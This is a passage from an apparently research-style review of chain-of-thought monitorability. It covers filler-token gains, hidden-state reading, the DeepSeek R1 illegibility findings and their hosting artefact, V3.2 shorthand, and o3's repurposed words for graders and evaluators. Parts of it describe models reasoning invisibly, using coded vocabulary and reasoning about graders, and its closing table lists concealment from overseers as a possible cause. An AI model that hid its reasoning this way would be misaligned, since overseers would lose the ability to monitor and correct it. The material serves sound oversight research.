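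The benefit has since appeared in many models that had no known training with filler. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave models 907 mostly easy competition maths problems and told them to answer immediately with a number. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45.2% right, and 51.0% when the numbers from 1 to 300 were added after the problem. Adding dots, adding "lorem ipsum" text or repeating the problem five times worked about as well. On generated arithmetic with five to seven operations, adding the numbers from 1 to 100 raised Opus 4.5's score from 46.8% to 58.7%. The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, so the ability had gone unnoticed for well over a year.

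Written reasoning helped far more than filler. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems when it could use up to 12,000 tokens for reasoning. Filler provided about 6 of the 45 percentage points that a full chain of thought adds. The competition problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and Greenblatt notes that filler might help only with arithmetic. Filler hurt Gemini 3 Pro, whose arithmetic score fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with it but rose to 68.3% when the prompt repeated the problem ten times.

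*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) compared thirteen models on similar arithmetic and on products of two four-digit numbers. The models saw ten solved examples and had to answer without written reasoning, either directly or after the numbers from 1 to 100. The results varied widely, as six of the models show.

| Model | Arithmetic, direct | Arithmetic, filler | Products, direct | Products, filler |
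|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on arithmetic, but the researchers couldn't start its answers for it, as they did for most of the other models, so the gain may reflect which responses they were able to use. The same caution applies to GPT-5.5. Even so, GPT-5.5 scored so high when answering directly that filler or written steps could add almost nothing, on problems that Opus 4.5 failed more than half the time.

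Higher accuracy with filler doesn't prove that the model uses the filler tokens to reason. In one test with Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler tokens' access to the question. The gain on multiplication remained, even though the model can't have been working on the question at those positions. The extra tokens may instead have changed how the model distributed its attention, or acted as a cue.

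They also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-235B to write its own filler, rewarding only the answer. On multiplication, the model settled within about 30 steps on colours, fruits and the words of the NATO spelling alphabet. This did little for its accuracy, and the training produced no lasting advantage from filler. A reader could easily look for meaning in these words, although the reward never required them to have any.

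### Looking behind the dots

Researchers have to examine the hidden states to find out what happens at filler positions. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, did this for two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They chose questions with a clear intermediate result, such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 54% to 72% on questions of this form and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations.

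The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to a hidden state from an earlier layer and lists the tokens that this state favours. When a question asked for the sum of two atomic numbers, the first number appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum didn't, so the researchers could see which step had failed.

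They then tested whether the answer depended on these hidden states. They took two questions with the same number to add but different facts, and moved the stored states for 100 dots from one question to the other. In 13% of cases, the model gave the answer to the question the dots came from. More often, that answer only moved up the model's list of candidates, typically from 96th place to 11th. The dots therefore influence the answer, but the model can still use the question itself.

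The equations help test the distinction between parallel and serial work, because each value depends on the one before. Filler still helped, which is compatible with the theory because the chain has only a handful of steps and both models have about 60 layers. With 25 dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as they did without any, but spread over more positions. In a written solution, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. The dots seem to give the model more room for a computation it could already attempt in a single pass, without making the chain longer.

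A person can read these states without already knowing the right answer. Brauer and colleagues collected the 50 tokens that stood out most across the dots and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.6, without the question or the answer. For questions the model had answered correctly, Sonnet identified the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and task. Sonnet inferred some of these values from context. For the atomic numbers in DeepSeek, it identified both values 82% of the time, and 39% of the time even after the researchers had replaced those values with random numbers, presumably because the list also included names of elements. The equations offered no such context, and the right value was among the top two numbers 82% of the time without Sonnet.

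So even when a model's text is meaningless, people can sometimes partly follow the accompanying computation by other means. But the method needs access to the hidden states and finds only what the output layer can turn into words. All the tasks had intermediate results with short names. A plan, or a judgement about which of two approaches looks better, might leave no token that names it.

### Harder problems with nothing written down

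In December 2026, the British institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures from the maths test. Without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models in the test reached about 6 minutes at most. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are, not of how long the model takes.

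Going from 6 minutes to 40 is 2.7 doublings in difficulty. Greenblatt estimated that repeating the problem, which helped the best models about as much as filler did, added around 0.4 doublings. The two scales aren't identical, but the gap suggests that improvements in the models now matter much more than filler tokens.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, links this ability to pretraining. Base models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought, and some architecture changes also help. A likely reason is that human writing often gives a result without the working. A web page may say that 23 boxes at $18 each cost $414, and a model that can multiply within its layers will predict "414" better than one that can't. Ordinary pretraining would then reward unwritten reasoning, even if no developer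 intended it.

Wang and colleagues call this ability an imperfect proxy for how well people can monitor a model. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its steps when it is free to, so researchers need to measure separately what models actually write. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers think Astra does reason less in visible text. That would matter because, according to *Monitoring Monitorability*, longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor.

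### Reading a thought that may also be filler

Pfau and colleagues point out that any text can act as filler if it is easy to produce and comes before a harder token. Suppose a model writes "Let me look at this carefully. The question asks for the total cost." While writing those words, the model could already be computing the cost in its hidden states, and it could then give the result without showing any steps. A person who checked every sentence would find no error but would miss the calculation.

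This also complicates tests that replace a thought to see whether the answer changes. Zaman and Srivastava replaced a whole paragraph with three dots, which removes both its content and most of the hidden states the model could use. If the answer changes, either loss could be the cause. Their models were small, and small models have so far gained little from filler without special training, so the loss of content is the more likely explanation. For a frontier model, it would be safer to use as many dots as the thought had tokens, and to compare the result with the original thought and with no thought at all. If the model did as well with the dots as with the original thought, it would have needed the extra tokens but not their content.

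## DeepSeek's reasoning models: mixed languages, gibberish and shorthand

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its reasoning models to give correct answers rather than to predict text. This makes them a harder test of readability than Quiet-STaR. A thought that helps to predict a web page usually has something in common with the writing on it, as "difficult" does with "trickiest". But the answer to a maths problem may be just "145", and any text that leads to it gets the full reward. DeepSeek also trained its model R1-Zero for far longer, with 10,400 steps and about 5.3 million scored attempts, while Huang and colleagues trained Quiet-STaR for 100 to 150 steps.

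### R1-Zero: a reward for the answer alone

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek made R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. Developers usually train a model on written solutions before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this stage because its researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. In the prompt, DeepSeek asked only for a reasoning process followed by an answer, each between its own markers.

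The reward was the sum of two equally weighted scores. For the first, a program compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code on test cases. For the second, it checked that the reasoning was between the right markers. Neither score depended on the content of the reasoning.

DeepSeek did use a KL penalty, but it could do little to keep the model's language close to the original. Its weight was 0.001, a hundredth of the weight in Viteri and colleagues' Markovian training. The researchers also replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps. The penalty therefore applied only to changes since the last replacement, so small changes could add up to a large one over many replacements.

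During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the maths competition AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer. DeepSeek counted ten words that often signal rechecking, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. Longer thoughts would contain more of these words anyway, but "wait" was nearly absent early in training and became common only after about step 8,000. In one published thought, which anyone who remembers school algebra can follow, an intermediate version of the model is solving an equation with nested square roots. After some correct algebra, it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again from the original equation.

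But DeepSeek also reports that R1-Zero's thoughts were hard to read and occasionally mixed English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study of the models, reports the same two problems.

DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the pretraining text, which was mostly in Chinese and English. This fits the argument about starting points. The model already uses the Chinese word for "distance" with that meaning, and is much more likely to produce it than the code word "lantern". If the Chinese and English words lead to the correct answer equally often, the reward favours neither, and the model can drift from one to the other. The mixing makes the thoughts harder for most people to read, but someone who reads both languages can still follow them because the words keep their usual meanings.

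### Readable examples and a language reward

DeepSeek made a second model, R1, partly to fix these faults. The researchers collected thousands of problems, had R1-Zero solve each one several times, and kept the thoughts that had a readable format and reached the right answer. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. When a thought mixed languages, DeepSeek-V3 translated it into the language of the question. The researchers fine-tuned V3-Base on these examples before starting reinforcement learning.

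DeepSeek rewrote the reasoning mainly to please users, who tend to find first-person reasoning more engaging. R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided first-person pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and says the vivid reasoning mostly reflects DeepSeek's own engineering. R1 also learned from edited thoughts, which may be easier to follow than the originals but less faithful records of how the model reached its answers.

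During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

r = number of words in the target language / number of words in the chain of thought.

If an English question leads to a thought with 95 English words and 5 Chinese ones, the language reward is 0.95, compared with 1 for a thought entirely in English. The difference of 0.05 is small compared with the reward of 1 for a correct answer, but its effect depends on the other attempts at the same question. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the average for all attempts at that question, and divides by their standard deviation.

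Suppose all sixteen attempts are correct, eight wholly in English and eight with 5% Chinese. Leaving out the format score, which is the same for all, the totals are 2.00 and 1.95. The average is 1.975 and the standard deviation is 0.025, so the scaled rewards are +1 and −1. Eight right and eight wrong answers in the same language would also get +1 and −1. So on questions that the model always answers correctly, a few Chinese words can lower the scaled reward as much as a wrong answer does on other questions. If the mixed-language attempts are correct and the English ones are wrong, the mixed-language attempts still score higher, 1.95 to 1.00.

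This reward measures which language the words belong to, not whether anyone can follow them. A list of unrelated English words would earn the full reward. So would a thought that gave familiar words new meanings, such as using "lantern" for "distance". Researchers have found familiar words with changed meanings in the thoughts of OpenAI's model o3.

DeepSeek tested the language-consistency reward by training a smaller model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with and without it. Language consistency stayed stable with the reward but gradually got worse without it, even though the model had started from the same readable examples as R1. Maths scores were about the same either way, and programming scores were slightly lower with the reward. So starting from readable examples wasn't enough to keep the language consistent when training rewarded only outcomes. But mixing languages seems to have done little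 for performance, at least in maths, so much of it was probably drift rather than the discovery of a better notation. The small loss in programming could mean that mixing helps there, or that the reward sometimes penalises technical terms that have no good equivalent in the target language.

DeepSeek's scores for successive versions give a rougher idea of what readability cost.

| Test | R1-Zero | After readable examples | After first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
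|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, maths | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024, Chinese maths olympiad | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, advanced science | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |

R1 finished 9 points below R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and 4 points below it on science, but 16 points above it on programming. DeepSeek attributes the drop in the second column to the small number of examples. Making R1's thoughts readable might have caused its lower final scores on the olympiad and science, but R1-Zero also had much more reinforcement learning, about 198 hours compared with about 80 for R1 on the same number of chips.

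### Why R1 is not an outcome-only model

Even after the first round with the language reward, DeepSeek found R1's output "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read". It had this model generate solutions, kept the correct ones, and removed any with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, which left about 600,000 reasoning samples. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* points out that the company then trained V3-Base on these samples instead of continuing to train the existing model. As with STaR's restarts, the earlier model's private use of a word could pass to the new one only through text that had passed the filter.

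A final round of reinforcement learning kept the language reward and added a safety reward that scored the whole response, including the thought. So R1's readable thoughts are evidence that these remedies work together. R1-Zero is more useful for studying outcome-only training, since R1 provides little evidence about its effects.

The remedies worked mainly for the languages DeepSeek trained on. All its reinforcement learning questions were in Chinese or English, and the company concedes that R1 may reason in English when someone asks in another language. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on maths problems in eight languages. The model kept to the language of the question when that was English or Chinese, but not when it was Arabic, Bengali, French, Swahili or Telugu. Someone who asks a question in Swahili may not be able to read reasoning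 written in English.

A later remedy limits which tokens the model can choose, instead of judging its thoughts. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes training with top-p sampling, in which the model chooses only among the most likely tokens, those that together make up, say, 95% of the probability. If a Chinese word has a 1% chance in the middle of an English sentence, it usually falls outside that set. The model then can't write it, and training can't reward it. The researchers applied the same restriction when they calculated the updates, because otherwise the probabilities in the two stages wouldn't match. They report that the combination preserved language consistency, which supports the idea that training favours what the model already tends to write. But they give no figures for this effect, and they also trained the model with a language-consistency reward, so it is hard to say how much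 the sampling contributed.

### A model grades the thoughts

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tried to measure legibility across 14 reasoning models. R1 answered 100 questions from GPQA Diamond three times each, without the multiple-choice options, which makes the questions harder. GPT-4o then read each thought and gave it a higher score the harder it was to read.

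R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30 and QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, 3.78. Smaller models trained on R1's output averaged about 3.3. The worst thoughts mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters, but the final answers were fluent. One of R1's thoughts about a chemistry question contains "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one" and soon after gives 2 as the number of possible products. Claude models' thoughts were much more legible. Larger models' thoughts tended to be less legible than those of smaller models with the same kind of training, and thoughts became less legible as questions got harder.

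Jose also tested whether the models needed the illegible text. He cut off each thought where its legibility fell below a threshold and made the model answer from the legible part. Accuracy fell by 53%, which suggested to Jose that the illegible parts contribute to performance.

This test measures whether the answer depends on the removed text, but cutting a thought short removes more than the gibberish. It also removes any sensible reasoning that came after it and the extra computation that even empty tokens can provide. The model may also have to answer halfway through a calculation. A better comparison would cut fully legible thoughts at the same points and measure how far accuracy falls. Another would replace only the gibberish with the same number of filler tokens.

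R1's scores were surprisingly close to R1-Zero's, only 0.29 points apart, even though R1 had a great deal of training for readability and R1-Zero had none. Either DeepSeek's readability training had barely worked, or something was wrong with the measurement.

### The same model on another host

DeepSeek published R1's weights, so any company can run the model and sell access to it. Jose had used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to such companies. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed that R1's thoughts were normally fluent and suspected that the company running the model for Jose had a faulty setup. A badly configured server can make the model produce "token soup", text that looks almost like randomly chosen tokens. This can affect the answer as well as the thought, unlike R1-Zero's mixing of languages.

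In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with a different host. The original run had sent all its requests to a company called Targon, according to its logs. By the rerun, only Azure and Novita still offered R1 through OpenRouter. Azure's responses often contained no final answer, apparently because the model reached a length limit while still thinking, so nostalgebraist used Novita.

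| | Targon, original run | Novita, rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Thoughts scored 3 or higher | 79.3% | 33% |
| Thoughts scored 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No thought in the rerun scored above 5. The figures for Targon come from Jose's stored data. The paper reports that 29.4% of R1's thoughts scored 7 or higher, and nostalgebraist could not explain the discrepancy. The contrast with the rerun is large with either figure.

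R1 gave better answers on Novita than on Targon, which suggests that Targon was at fault. If the gibberish had been an efficient private code that Novita somehow suppressed, R1 should have done worse on Novita. The increase in fully correct answers is small enough to be chance, but the fall in incorrect ones is harder to dismiss. The improvement was greatest where the original thoughts had been least legible. On questions with an average illegibility of 7 or more in the original run, 78% of the answers from Targon were wrong, compared with 48% of those from Novita. Both companies seem to have stored the model's weights at the same reduced precision, so precision doesn't explain the difference. A comparison with DeepSeek's own service would have settled the matter, but the company no longer offered R1.

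Jose replied that the rerun was convincing, that faulty hosting had contaminated the results, and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose had relied on OpenRouter's labels and said it would have been better to test the model's abilities on each host. Another reader had also struggled to reproduce the R1 result.

### Which findings survive

DeepSeek's own account of R1-Zero does not depend on any outside host, and its finding that language consistency declines during training without a language reward still holds. These are now the best evidence in this case that training only on outcomes can make thoughts harder to read, but they concern mixed languages and untidy text, not gibberish.

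The rerun invalidated Jose's score for R1 but did not cover R1-Zero or QwQ, so their scores are uncertain. Jose thought that the results for the Qwen models depended less on the host, but was not confident. The trend with difficulty is also doubtful, because harder questions lead to longer thoughts, which give a faulty server more chances to introduce errors. The finding that Claude's thoughts are more legible probably still holds, but it is weak evidence about outcome-only training unless we know how Anthropic trained those thoughts.

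The loss of accuracy after cutting the thoughts may be real, but if the gibberish came from a damaged copy of the model, the result may show only that this copy needed the rest of its thought to recover. Jose argues that illegible reasoning might help a model even if legible reasoning would help it more, and that this would still be a problem for oversight. In another experiment, Jose had collected 100 answers to each of 100 questions and found almost no overall link between the legibility of a thought and the correctness of its answer, though there were links in both directions for individual questions. Nostalgebraist agreed that the rerun compares gibberish with readable thoughts, not with stopping early. The rerun therefore doesn't show whether the gibberish helped more than stopping early would have.

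Jose had heard from others that the grader gave high scores to some thoughts that were legible but hard to follow. In the rerun, GPT-4o rated all three of the thoughts that scored 5 "moderately legible". Its explanation for one cited SMILES, a standard notation that writes molecules as strings of characters, and its explanation for another cited a convoluted discussion of chemical names. A chemist might have had no trouble with either. So a score of 5 can result from unfamiliar notation and a score of 9 from a broken server, and an average over many thoughts doesn't distinguish between them.

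A model grader can also score thoughts too highly, since it may understand text that a person can't, like the strings that Melamed and colleagues found. It may also give a good score to a fluent sentence in which one word is used in a new sense. To check a grader, researchers could have people with the right expertise read a sample of the same thoughts and explain what each step does.

### Shorthand in DeepSeek-V3.2

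Long thoughts are expensive, so developers often penalise length. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) gives an example of such a penalty, which its researchers used to make the open model GPT-OSS-120B compress its thoughts. The model answers a question several times. If any answer is wrong, there is no penalty, and each response gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If all the answers are correct, the reward for each response is

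r = 1 − (length − median length) / (maximum length − median length),

except that responses at or below the median keep the full reward of 1. Take five correct responses of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens. The first three get 1, the fourth gets 0.5 and the longest gets 0, the same as a wrong answer. As the responses get shorter, the median falls too, so the pressure continues until the model starts to make mistakes. Nothing in the formula distinguishes cutting a useless detour from squeezing the same reasoning into clipped notes.

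DeepSeek trained its later model V3.2 on reasoning tasks with a reward for correct answers, a length penalty and a language-consistency reward, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2*. The model's thoughts become terse as they go on. On puzzles about the order of events named after animals, they begin in nearly complete sentences, but later the model more often drops verbs such as "is" and "are" and leaves out the space after commas and other punctuation marks. A Chinese phrase such as 至少, "at least", sometimes appears in the middle of an English line, where it fits the meaning.

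The language reward is too weak to prevent this, because one Chinese word in a thought of 2,000 words lowers it by only 0.0005. When DeepSeek trained R1, it divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, which could have magnified such a small difference, but it no longer did so when it trained V3.2.

It would be natural to see the clipped style as the first stage of a new, compressed language that the length penalty has produced. In that case, the shorthand should save tokens, since the penalty counts tokens. Often it doesn't. In one thought, the model sets up abbreviations for the animals:

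| Word | Tokens | Abbreviation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | Bd | 1 |

None of the abbreviations takes fewer tokens than the word it replaces, and two take twice as many. In another example, a passage takes 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the words written out in full. The model also used tokens to set up the abbreviations.

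Abbreviating words saves people effort when they take notes by hand, but it may not save a language model any tokens, because a common word is usually a single token and an unusual pair of letters may need two. The abbreviations therefore look like an imitation of human notes, which the model would have seen in pretraining. A spelling mistake also suggests imitation. In one thought, a model wrote 也不知到, which makes no sense, where 也不知道 ("also don't know") would fit. Both phrases end in a character pronounced dào. People often type Chinese by spelling out the sound and picking a character from a list, so they can easily pick the wrong one. A language model doesn't type, so it probably learned the mistake from text that people typed.

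These few examples aren't a systematic sample, and they don't fully rule out the length penalty as a cause of the shorthand. Abbreviating "Dog" saves no tokens, but leaving out "is" saves one. The penalty could have made the model favour a terse human style because it omits verbs, and the model could have picked up the useless abbreviations as part of that style.

A model that imitates human notes may still be hard to read, because people often can't read each other's notes, or even their own after a few months. But notes with ordinary abbreviations are easier to decode than a new language, especially when the model defines the abbreviations.

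DeepSeek also made a variant called V3.2-Speciale with a weaker length penalty. Comparing the two models' thoughts on the same puzzles would give a first idea of how much of the shorthand comes from the penalty. Other training differences could also affect the comparison, because Speciale was trained only on reasoning tasks and with additional data for mathematical proofs.

### A length penalty on single sentences

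Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, tested the effect of a length penalty by varying it while keeping everything else the same. They studied the text that models write for users, not the models' thoughts.

The researchers gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, a structured description of an event and had it write one English sentence. The sentence usually had two correct phrasings, one a token shorter than the other. For example, the model could write "knew the answer was wrong" or "knew that the answer was wrong", and "gave his wife a gift" or "gave a gift to his wife". The reward was 1 for a correct sentence in the right format, minus a penalty for each token. They tried four penalties, from 0 to 0.1 per token, each with and without a KL penalty, and ran every combination three times.

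Without the KL penalty, any length penalty above zero made the model choose the shorter version almost every time, leaving out the optional "that" in over 98% of cases. People tend to include "that" when the next words are hard to predict, which helps readers, and the model had mostly stopped doing this. With the KL penalty, the shift was more gradual. Under the formula used above for Markovian training, if the shorter version saves one token, the strongest length penalty multiplies its odds against the longer one by about 12.

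The runs with no penalty of either kind may be even more relevant to the drift in R1-Zero. Both versions then earned exactly the same reward, but training still pushed the model to one extreme or the other. The share of shorter sentences ended anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the random seed. This is a small-scale version of the code book situation, except that both choices were good English, so the drift did no harm.

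The model also learned to leave out "that" in phrases that were not in the training, such as "was sure the door was locked". Of four unrelated kinds of phrasing, only the possessive changed, from "the roof of the old house" to "the old house's roof", and only without the KL penalty. The model's choice between "to" and "in order to" barely changed, although "to" would have saved two tokens.

The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar without anyone asking for brevity. A missing "that" may slow a reader down for a moment, but Clark and colleagues did not test comprehension, so the experiment does not show that the result is unreadable. Their checking program required every phrase of the event to appear word for word, so the model could not have shortened "dog" to "Dg". A model's reasoning is not normally checked this way, so its wording can change more.

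Clark and colleagues also looked for dense writing in 14 models' replies and essays. They counted features that make English harder to process, such as rare word pairs, strings of three or more nouns, and clauses without an optional "that". They compared each sentence with a version translated into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording. Most of the recent models used more of these features than the translations did. In the open Olmo family, the difference grew from the base model to the instruction-following model and again to the reasoning model. This fits the idea that rewarding correct answers encourages dense writing, but the three versions differ in other ways too. Density can also fall from one model to the next, as Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of these features.

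The sentences in the Clark experiment came to use fewer tokens, as we would expect if the penalty caused the change. V3.2's abbreviations did not save tokens, so the penalty is a poor explanation for them. To test which of V3.2's other changes the penalty might explain, researchers could rewrite a large sample of its thoughts in full English and count the tokens saved by each kind of shortening. Dropped words that save many tokens would be the most likely to come from the penalty, and those are the changes to watch as training continues.

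## OpenAI's o3: familiar words with changed meanings

DeepSeek-V3.2's clipped notes look odd, and a reader soon learns that "Dg" means "Dog". A thought is more misleading when it looks normal but uses a familiar word in a new sense. The best-documented examples come from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI doesn't show users o3's raw thoughts, so outsiders rely mostly on transcripts and word counts that OpenAI published with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

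Some of o3's thoughts fill up with a few words that make no sense in context, such as "disclaim", "illusions", "overshadow" and "marinade". One passage reads "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist writes that o3's thoughts about hard science questions typically start in an odd but understandable style and soon turn into strings like this one.

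Other thoughts contain nearly normal sentences that use a familiar word in a special sense. For example, o3 uses "watchers" for people or programs that might be checking its work. A reader can guess that meaning, but "scoreboard" and "aggregator" are harder, and someone who takes them literally will misunderstand a sentence that seems clear.

### Counting words

Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, measured how unusual o3's vocabulary is by dividing each word's frequency in its reasoning by the word's frequency in general web text. For "overshadow", the ratio reached about 60,000 on GPQA, the set of science questions that Jose also used. 1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, quotes ratios for "marinade" of 8,344 on science questions and 6,943 on tests of whether the model behaves as its developers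 intend. If "marinade" appears once in a million words of web text, a ratio of 8,344 means that o3 uses it about eight times in every thousand words of reasoning.

For comparison, "delves" is the best-known sign of AI influence on scientific writing. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) reports that the word's rate in scientific abstracts rose about 68-fold, from 0.21 per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. The ratio for "marinade" is more than a hundred times larger. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because people wrote many of the 2024 abstracts without a chatbot, which lowers the ratio for "delves".

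A word can have a high ratio because many thoughts use it or because a few repeat it. Suppose 100 thoughts of 1,000 words each contain "marinade" 830 times in total. Each thought might contain it about eight times, or ten thoughts might repeat it 83 times each while the other ninety read normally. Counting the share of thoughts that contain the word would distinguish these cases. Technical words also score highly, since "ketone" is far more common in chemists' writing than on the average web page. A fairer baseline for o3 would be another model's thoughts on the same questions.

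The method also can't detect a change of meaning. If a model used "lantern" to mean "distance" as often as the web mentions lanterns, the ratio would be 1.

### The same word at different checkpoints

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined the meanings of o3's words directly. They compared checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from successive points in a stage of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its abilities, before any safety training. For each use of "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" in five test scenarios, they recorded whether the word referred to something inside the scenario or to something outside it, such as whatever would grade the model's work.

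Early in this stage, o3 rarely used the four words. Later it used them more often, and a larger share of those uses referred to something outside the scenario. Schoen and Nitishinskaya conclude that the same term changed meaning during training.

Their comparison is the closest thing to a direct observation of semantic drift in a large commercial model, but a change of topic could produce the same pattern. They also report that o3 began to reason much more about grading during this stage. A model that writes more about graders will use every word for a grader more often, even if no word has changed its meaning. The invented counts below show two ways to get the same result.

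| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint, new topic | Late checkpoint, new meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of whatever grades the work | 100 | 4,500 | 450 |
| Mentions that call it a "scoreboard" | 4 | 180 | 180 |
| Ordinary uses of "scoreboard" | 6 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of "scoreboard" uses that mean the grader | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Share of grader mentions that use "scoreboard" | 4% | 4% | 40% |

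In both late columns, "scoreboard" appears 200 times instead of 10, and 90% of the uses refer to the grader. They differ only in how often the model mentions the grader, and therefore in the last row. In the middle column, the model mentions the grader more often but is no more likely than before to call it "scoreboard". In the last column, "scoreboard" has become a common name for the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could calculate the last row by collecting every passage about grading and counting the names o3 uses for the grader at each checkpoint.

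Unlike the other examples, "autop" isn't an ordinary English word. o3 uses it for various things related to automatic testing, and writes "autop-run" for what seems to be a test program. In an online discussion, Schoen reported that the term was almost absent at the start of the same training stage and became much more common. Schoen guesses that it comes from AutoPrompt, a 2020 method for generating prompts automatically. More interest in testing could make an existing term more common, but it doesn't explain why o3 came to use such an obscure one.

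### "Redwood" and "Myself"

METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being evaluated but attributed the evaluation to the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Schoen and Nitishinskaya aren't sure that this was a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything related to AI safety or evaluation. In their five scenarios, the model they studied wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". In one scenario, "Redwood" appeared about 0.35 times per 1,000 tokens of reasoning. The uses varied, but most related to deception, evaluation or alignment.

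The word "Redwood" seems to have broadened as "hoover" did in British English, where it can mean any vacuum cleaner. If a thought attributes a test to "Redwood", a reader may conclude that the model is wrong about who wrote the test, when the word may only mean that the test looks like safety research. The published figures for "Redwood" compare scenarios rather than checkpoints, so they don't show when its use broadened.

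o3 also writes "Myself" with a capital letter in the middle of sentences. Schoen thinks it often names the part of the model that writes the thought, as distinct from ChatGPT, which answers the user. Nostalgebraist had the same idea at first but later found that "Myself" read much like "I" or "we". One thought published by OpenAI supports both readings, since it contains "Myself (analysis channel)" and, soon afterwards, "Myself as ChatGPT". The analysis channel is where o3 writes its thoughts. If two people who have read many of these thoughts can't agree on a pronoun, a newcomer has little chance of getting it right.

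Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find words like "watchers". Such words don't stand out in a frequency count or look wrong in a sentence, as "overshadow" does, so somebody has to read many passages, guess at the special use, and check that guess against more passages. Someone reading quickly, or a language model working as a grader, may supply a sensible meaning without noticing that the word is being used unusually.

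To help with this search, researchers could feed a late checkpoint's thoughts to an early checkpoint and record the probability the early one assigns to each word. If the early checkpoint gives "scoreboard" a very low probability in a passage where the late checkpoint gives it a high one, the word goes on a list for people to examine. This would pick out new uses of common words as well as rare words, but also new topics.

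### Do the repeated words do anything?

1a3orn describes six possible causes of strange thoughts, any of which could act together, and suggests evidence that would point to each.

| Cause | What the strange words would be | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Better language | A more efficient way to reason | Removing them hurts performance a great deal |
| Leftovers | Habits with no function | Removing them does little or no harm |
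| Context refresh | A break from a repetitive line of thought | They come in long runs, and removing them does some harm |
| Concealment | A way to hide reasoning from people | They are more common where people are likely to check |
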